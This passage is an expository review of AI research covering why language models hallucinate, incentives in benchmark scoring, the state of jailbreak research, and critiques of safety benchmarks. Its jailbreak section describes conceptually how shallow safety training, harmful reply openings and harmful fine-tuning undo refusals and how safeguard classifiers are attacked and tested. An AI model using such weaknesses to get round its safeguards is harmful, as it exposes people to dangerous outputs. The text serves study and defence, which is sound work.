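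A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The formula allows this because δ is then 1, which cancels the first term. The formula therefore guarantees errors only for models with a small δ, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces such models. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If a model gave the texts in T too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities down or up by the same factor would reduce this average, so training would normally correct this. A small δ is a weak form of *calibration*, which here means a match between the model's probabilities and frequencies in the training text.

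Hallucination is therefore not inevitable for every system. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would imitate human text very poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

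### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can learn to judge it. Birthdays don't, and no amount of cleverness will reveal a date that the training text never mentions. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. Suppose the training data has 100 million examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%. With m = 364, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, so a model with δ = 0 would be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues put the figure at 20%, which is a good approximation for very large training sets. With only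 a million examples, the same formula gives a minimum error rate of 8%.

Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts the data leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The model could memorize the once-mentioned facts and get them right. If a collection mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people who appear only once, the next mention has roughly a 20% chance of concerning somebody new. If a model is asked about people in the same proportions, about 20% of the questions will concern people missing from its training data. A model that imitates the training text faithfully will give a date for them as readily as for anyone else.

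The theorem fits some familiar behaviour. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text names every capital many times. But the theorem accounts less well for the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that books and articles usually appear in many places, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet models have often invented them. Court decisions probably have a low singleton rate too, because later decisions cite them, so the rate may explain little about the false cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

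Kalai and colleagues suggest that errors in references may come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The quiz formula also applies here, because a model that represents something badly will also judge it badly. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it replied 2 or 3 each time. Language models process chunks of text such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

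### Evidence and objections

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained simple word-pair models on facts about films and fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. In the word-pair models, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%. The theory allows the hallucination rate to rise more slowly than this share because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

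The theory also suggests an odd remedy, deliberately making a model less calibrated. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training, and the hallucination rate of T5-Small, a model with an older design, fell by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, which is built more like today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. The experiments support the theory's account of the cause more strongly than they support the remedy. They are not a fully independent check, because Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala reviewed Miao and Kearns's paper for the journal that published it.

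Miao and Kearns mention lawyers submitting invented cases as a reason hallucination matters, and cite a news story about the $5,000 fine. This link between a publicized failure and root-cause research is direct but weak, since researchers often open a paper with a famous example. Kalai had co-written a paper on invented references by May 2023, a month before the fine.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, set out the assumptions of an earlier theory that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. In that theory, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text might produce, true or not, and all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be facts. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned to add can tell that 412 + 93 is 505 and not 506, even if it has seen neither statement. The newer quiz formula avoids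 this assumption, but the result about singletons still requires every answer to be random and independent of the others, which rules out cases such as twins, where a model could work out one birthday from the other.

Das and Srivastava also show that calibration matters less than the earlier theory suggested. They define *innovation* as the total probability a model gives to statements that are not in its training data. Under the 2024 assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent this. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also produces only statements from its training data. Few people would want a chatbot with that limit, so in practice a model needs a way to identify which new sentences are safe.

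### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful and accurate, which could remove many of the errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks hinder this by rewarding guesses. If a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Web search doesn't change this, because a model whose search fails still does better by guessing.

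Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer most of the questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini would rank higher, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

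The proposed alternative is to penalize mistakes and say so in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that the test demands. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

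| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

American college entrance tests once penalized wrong answers, and some Indian ones have too. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an *open rubric*, and that existing benchmarks should adopt the rule. They argue that a separate hallucination test will have little influence if every famous benchmark still rewards guessing. Stating the penalty also lets a single model do well at every penalty level, since it can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, when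 it was instructed to make its best guess.

The researchers examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to find out how common the problem is. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains factual errors. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and several of them test mathematics or programming, where a wrong answer is often a failed attempt rather than an invented fact, but the tests are widely used and the pattern is clear.

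### An experiment with open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether the scoring rule would affect a developer's decision to adopt a fix. The fix was simple: a model answers each SimpleQA question twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. These were the average scores when the questions did not mention any rule:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the fix | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 1 and the fix |
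|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The fix raised every model's penalized score but lowered its accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, the fix improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. But at a penalty of zero the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so that result shows only that a second attempt can improve accuracy.

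The first table column in which the fix improved scores was the one where mistakes were penalized but the models weren't told. Penalizing mistakes was therefore enough to make the fix worthwhile. Stating the rule separately raised GPT-5's penalized score without the fix from 0.05 to 0.18, presumably because the model then guessed less. The models still guessed too much when the penalty was large. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the fix, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

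None of this proves that benchmarks are the reason hallucination has persisted. A developer could test that by training the same model twice, choosing among versions by accuracy the first time and by a score that penalizes wrong answers the second, and comparing the hallucination rates. Kalai and colleagues did not do this. Developers also don't always follow the incentive. In Kalai and colleagues' own example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. They also report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, which happened while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

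They also acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident an answer should be. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a three-point penalty for wrong answers, but still guess when a lawyer asks for precedents. The categories "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are also crude, because a good answer may give part of the information and mark the rest as doubtful.

### What happens inside a model

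A scoring rule can teach a model when to abstain only if the model has some internal sign of its own ignorance. In 2025, interpretability researchers traced the internal steps that determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers a question about a person. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model did not recognize. The model supplied "pickleball" when used in its raw form to continue a sentence, but as a chatbot it said that it could not find such a person. This is consistent with the view that pretraining encourages plausible guesses and later training suppresses some of them.

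A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active in the chatbot by default. When the model recognizes a name, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress that group and the model answers "basketball". The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Recognizing his name had partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, although the model could not correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model declined to answer. Apparently, it had responded to a familiar name as if it had the answer. But these were a few selected examples, and the interventions had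 to be very strong. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general mechanism in ten smaller models with public weights. They used questions with no known answer, questions about passages that did not contain the answer, and questions that required a missing document. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible beginning of its reply. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a beginning such as "I don't know" from the highest score for any other. They predicted that the model would answer only if the difference was positive, and this was correct in 97.6% of cases.

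The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But it was positive for an average of 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers made answering more likely, and those in later layers made it less likely, but often by too little to change the outcome. The researchers conclude that hallucination results from a failure of control rather than a lack of knowledge.

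That conclusion is too simple. For a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference ranks them correctly about 81% of the time, so the signal is useful but often wrong. For some of the 27%, the model may have had no sign that the question was unanswerable. Amplifying the components that favour abstaining, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the number of unjustified answers, so their weakness can't be the whole problem. But a small classifier that used the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points better than the model at deciding whether to answer, which suggests that the model does not use all the information it has.

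This supports part of Kalai and colleagues' theory. Models often have information that would help them abstain, so better training incentives could plausibly reduce hallucination. The internal evidence does not show why models don't learn to use this information, and benchmark scores are only one possible reason.

### Changes in scoring by late 2026

Two months after the preprint, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark based partly on the preprint's argument. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 factual questions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, and the instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. Only three of the first 36 models tested scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. A model that abstained on every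 question would have come fourth, so the score should be read alongside a measure of knowledge. Artificial Analysis later listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

The company also added the test to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report on version 4.0, the new tests replaced three that leading models had largely mastered, so concern about hallucination was not the only reason for the change. Version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives 10% of the total to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it.

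Those weights discourage some guessing. For a model that gets half the questions right and gives wrong answers to 30% of the rest, another guess would raise its total only if the model were more than about 59% sure. But this scoring applies to only 15% of the index. "I don't know" earns nothing on HLE-Diamond, a test of expert questions that counts for 10%, and most of the programming and science tests also give credit only for success. Outside the index, Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work that gives a task zero if the response contains any material hallucination, a much harsher penalty than the index applies.

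Developers have moved in the same direction, though unevenly. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 included a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers. But Google used plain accuracy on SimpleQA when it announced Gemini 3.

Some researchers have changed the reward used in training. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a method that has a model produce several answers to a question, then rewards it for keeping an answer when the answers largely agree and dropping it when they don't. In tests, the method balanced answering and abstaining better than the methods it was compared with. No major leaderboard appears to have adopted open rubrics with a range of stated penalties,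 and developers seldom publish the rewards they use in training, where a change would matter most.

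## Expert assessments of jailbreak research

In *Position* (2026), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr warn that research on attacking and defending language models may be heading for another decade without meaningful progress. A central difficulty is that nobody can check whether a chatbot's reply is harmful in the way that a grader can check a birthday against a record. Carlini and Tramèr also re-tested many of the defences for image classifiers.

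Jailbreaks such as DAN became famous within months of ChatGPT's release, before anyone had defined them as a research problem. Researchers who had been studying small changes to images then took up a problem that the public had found in a released product.

### The case that the field is stuck

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes each colour value by no more than a set amount and the classifier gives the wrong label. Anyone can check both conditions. A jailbreak succeeds if the reply is harmful, and Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Some instructions sound dangerous but would not work, and people without training in the subject often can't recognize them.

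Researchers limit how much an attacker can change a picture because the correct label depends on the picture. If somebody replaces a cat with a dog, the correct label becomes "dog". But a chatbot should never give out certain information, whatever the user types, so researchers nearly always let the attacker use any text. Some also let the attacker retrain the model. That would be pointless with an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain one can make it inaccurate. But someone looking for dangerous information may not care that retraining has made the chatbot worse at everything else.

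The lack of a limit or a precise goal also makes defences harder to build. Adversarial training on pictures relies on gradients, but text has no small steps between words, and nobody can write "harmful" as a formula for a computer to maximize. Even when researchers substitute a simpler goal, the search is close to random. According to Rando and colleagues, human experts find the strongest jailbreaks, so developers mostly train their models against attacks they already know. No existing defence against jailbreaks comes with a mathematical proof, as some defences against small changes to pictures do.

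Testing is unreliable too. Researchers usually have another language model judge the replies, and many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. A judge may also miss the same harmful replies that the defence misses. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful replies and the judge recognizes 80 of them. If the defence is a filter that works much like the judge, it may block the same 80. The measured success rate is then zero, although 20 harmful replies have reached the user.

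A defence can also look perfect by refusing everything, so researchers have to test whether the chatbot is still useful. No single test can cover everything people use chatbots for. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test and gets a different result may not know whether the first result was wrong or the company has since patched the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly acknowledges that without a complete, reproducible procedure, testers can't easily tell differences between systems from differences in how they ran the test.

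The claim in the paper's full title that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress" is stronger than its argument. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack. They complain that most models still produce harmful replies under attack, and that nobody can reliably measure the improvement. They support this with case studies rather than a systematic comparison of defences over time.

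Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. For scientific understanding, they want narrow, exactly defined problems, and suggest fixed-length jailbreaks as a possible example. A jailbreak in the news gives researchers a reason to demonstrate the danger or to stop it, but much less reason to study a simplified version that no user will encounter. Publicity may therefore have drawn researchers away from the problems where progress is easiest to measure. Rando and colleagues do not claim this, and nobody appears to have tested it.

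### Why safety training is fragile

Some researchers did look for a cause, and one explanation has led to several proposed remedies. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared language models with and without safety training. At each point in a harmful reply, they measured how much the two versions' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed. The versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin.

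The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder, given that opening)

Training can make harmful replies very unlikely by reducing only the probability that a reply begins badly. Suppose that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, while the probability that a reply continues badly after a bad beginning stays at 0.9. The overall probability of a harmful reply falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, and the model will look safe in ordinary tests. But a reply that does begin badly still has a 90% chance of continuing badly.

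Starting a reply with a refusal has the opposite effect, even in a model without safety training. One such version of Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers made its replies begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

Qi and colleagues suggest that models never learn to recover after starting a harmful reply because safety training rarely includes examples of this. People who write example replies don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. A model that learns from its own replies soon begins them with refusals, so it also gets little practice at recovering.

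To provide that practice, the researchers gave a safety-trained Llama 2 model further training that included 256 harmful replies that break off and turn into refusals. They then tried three kinds of attack. The success rate of the kind that most directly exploits the opening fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. On a common set of requests, the other two fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model remained almost as useful as before.

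Changing the supposed cause changed the outcome, which is good evidence that shallow training contributes to jailbreaks. The evidence that the remedy works is weaker, because all three kinds of attack were older than the remedy, and many image defences failed only against attacks designed specifically for them.

Retraining on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety training. In another experiment, such retraining raised an ordinary Llama 2 model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when the researchers limited how much it could change the first five tokens of a reply. A company that retrains models for its customers could impose this limit, but an attacker with a private copy of the model would leave it out.

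Later papers looked for the cause of the shallowness. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces it to a learning signal that is strong at the start of a reply and fades as the reply goes on. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the fading to models' tendency to continue as they have begun. Once a reply has started as a refusal, the rest is easy to predict, so the later words teach the model little. The paper also argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening. If so, making refusals last somewhat longer may not be enough.

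Other researchers have used the explanation to design new training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between tokens 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model assess a request before committing to an answer. But that paper describes the safety training of current models as shallow, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls deep safety training "an open challenge".

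The explanation may also apply less widely than its popularity suggests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from selected models and settings. Researchers have found parts of some models that control refusals, but this doesn't prove that safety as a whole is just a filter added on top.

### Filters around the model

A company can protect a chatbot without repairing its safety training by adding a *safeguard classifier*, usually a smaller model that reads the conversation and blocks harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's version, trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests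 by 0.38 percentage points. Outsiders whom Anthropic invited to attack the system found one *universal jailbreak*, a strategy that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found further weaknesses in this kind of system, which arose partly because it judged requests and replies separately. Their replacement reads the two together. To limit computation, it screens every exchange with a *probe*, a tiny classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity, and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The probe builds on Anthropic's interpretability research, so studying the inside of models has helped to build a filter even though it has not fully explained jailbreaks.

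In the researchers' tests, a serious weakness was an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
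| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version adds only about 1% to the cost of running the chatbot, but its effect on refusals is less clear. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the newer comparison, however, the old type of system refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

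The final version's record is also based on just one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, that many attempts would have revealed 3.7 on average, but would have revealed one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together provide firmer evidence, with 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate.

Results like these depend on who does the testing. No participant in Anthropic's testing programme found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak.

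Some independent evidence suggests that safeguards differ in strength. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. It said weaker models could produce the same demonstration, but it trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour.

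The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The classifier was a patch for one publicized failure and took less than three weeks. However, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, so much of the shift in effort came before the failure.

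The dispute also led to work on definitions. Anthropic drafted a severity scale that considers how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to obtain and use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system in November. Such scales could help companies and governments decide which jailbreaks matter, but they rely on judgement, so they don't give researchers the exact goal that Rando and colleagues say is missing.

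### Does a good filter make the cause less urgent?

Patching works to some extent for a chatbot that a company runs itself. If a filter adds 1% to computing costs, refuses one request in 2,000 and stops nearly all attackers, the company has good reason to use it without waiting for an explanation of why the attacks work. Carlini is pessimistic but still works on additional layers of defense. He is a co-author of *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude assessed each conversation after replying. With a false-positive rate of 1%, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

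Even a low false-positive rate can create many false alarms. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, the method would catch 780 of them (78%) and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable for choosing conversations to review, but not for blocking them.

Filters are also learned systems, so attackers may fool them too. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activity. Rando and colleagues are wary of defences that rely on internal activity, because similar detectors for adversarial pictures eventually failed. The researchers who broke them knew exactly how the detectors worked, whereas most people attacking Claude don't know how its filter works. This secrecy probably makes the filter more effective, but it also prevents outsiders from testing it thoroughly.

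Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without a filter, so the model's safety depends on its training. Finding out why safety training is fragile therefore remains urgent for these models, however good the filters on commercial chatbots become.

Some of the drawbacks of filters have little to do with the cause of jailbreaks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had reduced these diversions by about 85%, but the classifier still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. A vaccine researcher and someone developing a weapon may ask the same question, and even with a complete explanation of jailbreaks, the company could not tell which of them is asking. Anthropic plans to give trusted researchers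 separate access.

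## How benchmarks direct the response

Jailbreak researchers lack an exact goal that they can measure. Critics of machine learning as a whole often complain instead that researchers care too much about what they can measure, and mostly blame *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule.

According to one argument, after a failure becomes known, somebody collects examples of it and turns them into a test that scores each model. Researchers can then publish a paper by showing that their method scores higher than earlier ones. Someone who spends a year finding out why the failure happens may have no score to show, and so may find it harder to publish. If so, ambitious researchers will look for whatever raises the score, which is often a patch.

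### From failures to tests

There is good evidence that researchers turn failures into tests. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviews 144 public text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. Researchers published 17 of them in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The datasets include 112 intended only for evaluation and just six that consist of examples of good conversations for training models.

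The datasets' subjects roughly followed the news. Of the 25 datasets published up to 2021, 14 dealt with bias. Datasets designed to get past a model's safety training became common only after August 2023, and the review found 13 of them. As with the counts of papers, the release of ChatGPT could explain this timing without any effect of publicity. The review also relied partly on suggestions from people on Twitter and Reddit, who may have remembered recent datasets best.

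Röttger and colleagues found that developers announcing new models, and the creators of popular benchmark collections, used only a small fraction of the available datasets. A new test for a publicized failure therefore influences research only if it becomes one of the few that people compete on.

### What the scores measure

A higher score might come from a patch, from a repair of the cause, or simply from a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often capability could account for it. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and combined them:

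capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's score on one test, and the weights w spread the models out as much as possible. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve tests. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relation, and −100% means reversed rankings. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

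In this table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour:

| Subject of the benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Replies that people prefer (two benchmarks) | 62.1% and 78.7% |
| Knowledge of ethics | 82.2% |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| Bias (three benchmarks) | −37.3%, 28.5% and 33.2% |
| Misleading or altered text (three benchmarks) | 45.8% to 81.5% |
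| Resistance to jailbreaks (three benchmarks) | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three subjects) | −87.5% to −81.1% |

TruthfulQA is the closest of these to a test of hallucination. A company could probably score higher on it by training a larger model, without studying false statements or doing anything specific to prevent them. Capability probably explains much of the variation in scores. The more capable chat models may also have received better safety training, but the correlation between capability and score was still 69.7% among models without the additional training that turns them into chatbots.

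More capable models did not resist jailbreaks better, so a high score on jailbreak benchmarks required work specifically on jailbreaks. A filter that recognizes the tested prompts could produce the same score as a repair of the underlying weakness. Among image classifiers, resistance to altered pictures had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy, which is consistent with the loss of accuracy caused by adversarial training.

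The choice of formula can also matter. The *Brier score* is a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, and lower is better. For a group of answers given with the same confidence, it works out as

(share correct − confidence)² + share correct × (1 − share correct)

Lower Brier scores are better, but a poorly calibrated model can still score better than a perfectly calibrated one. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, where the first term is the squared calibration error. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 85% confidence is off by ten points but scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. In the experiments on language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term.

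Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability. That proportion depends on which benchmarks they picked, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. They use the term *safetywashing* for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, and they think companies do this most under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. If they are right, a publicized failure could lead a company to advertise a better score without doing new work on the failure, but they did not test this.

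Many benchmarks also lack a clear definition of what they measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of their subject or none at all. Slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in a review of 210 safety benchmarks. A vague definition makes patching easier because a method can succeed by changing only the behaviour the test covers, as the early fixes for biased word vectors did.

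*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks, and sorts the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, misaligned incentives and cheating. The team started from well-known critiques and followed their citations, so the review is useful for identifying what can go wrong but not for estimating how often it does. As an example of cheating, Branford and Kraft cite a statement by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that the team behind the company's Llama 4 models had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

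### A few datasets and a single culture

Researchers do concentrate on a small number of tests. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognizing faces, in a public catalogue of machine-learning research. For each task they calculated the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has n datasets, xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

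G = n/(n − 1) × (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²x̄)

The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, one with 70 uses and three with 10 each. The average is 25 and the differences add up to 360, so G = 4/3 × 360/800 = 0.60. The median for real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses.

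The increase was smaller for language tasks, and in some versions of the analysis it disappeared or reversed. Hallucination and jailbreaks are mainly problems of language models, and most research on them came after 2020, so this study supports the critics less for those two failures than for image recognition. Koch and colleagues also point out that some concentration is healthy. Researchers need to use a benchmark repeatedly to find out whether it is good, and some data is too expensive for most institutions to collect.

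Concentrating research on a few benchmarks can also help the search for root causes. Ilyas and colleagues ran their wrong-label experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that many inventors of defences also used. Because the collection was familiar and freely available, critics could quickly repeat the experiment and vary it.

The claim that scores decide what gets published rests mostly on history and interviews. For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. They trace benchmarking to DARPA, the American military's research agency, which had spent decades giving large grants to a few famous researchers without a reliable way to judge the results. In 1985, DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a competition between teams building speech-recognition programs. DARPA would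 fund the program that correctly transcribed the most words from recordings the teams had not seen.

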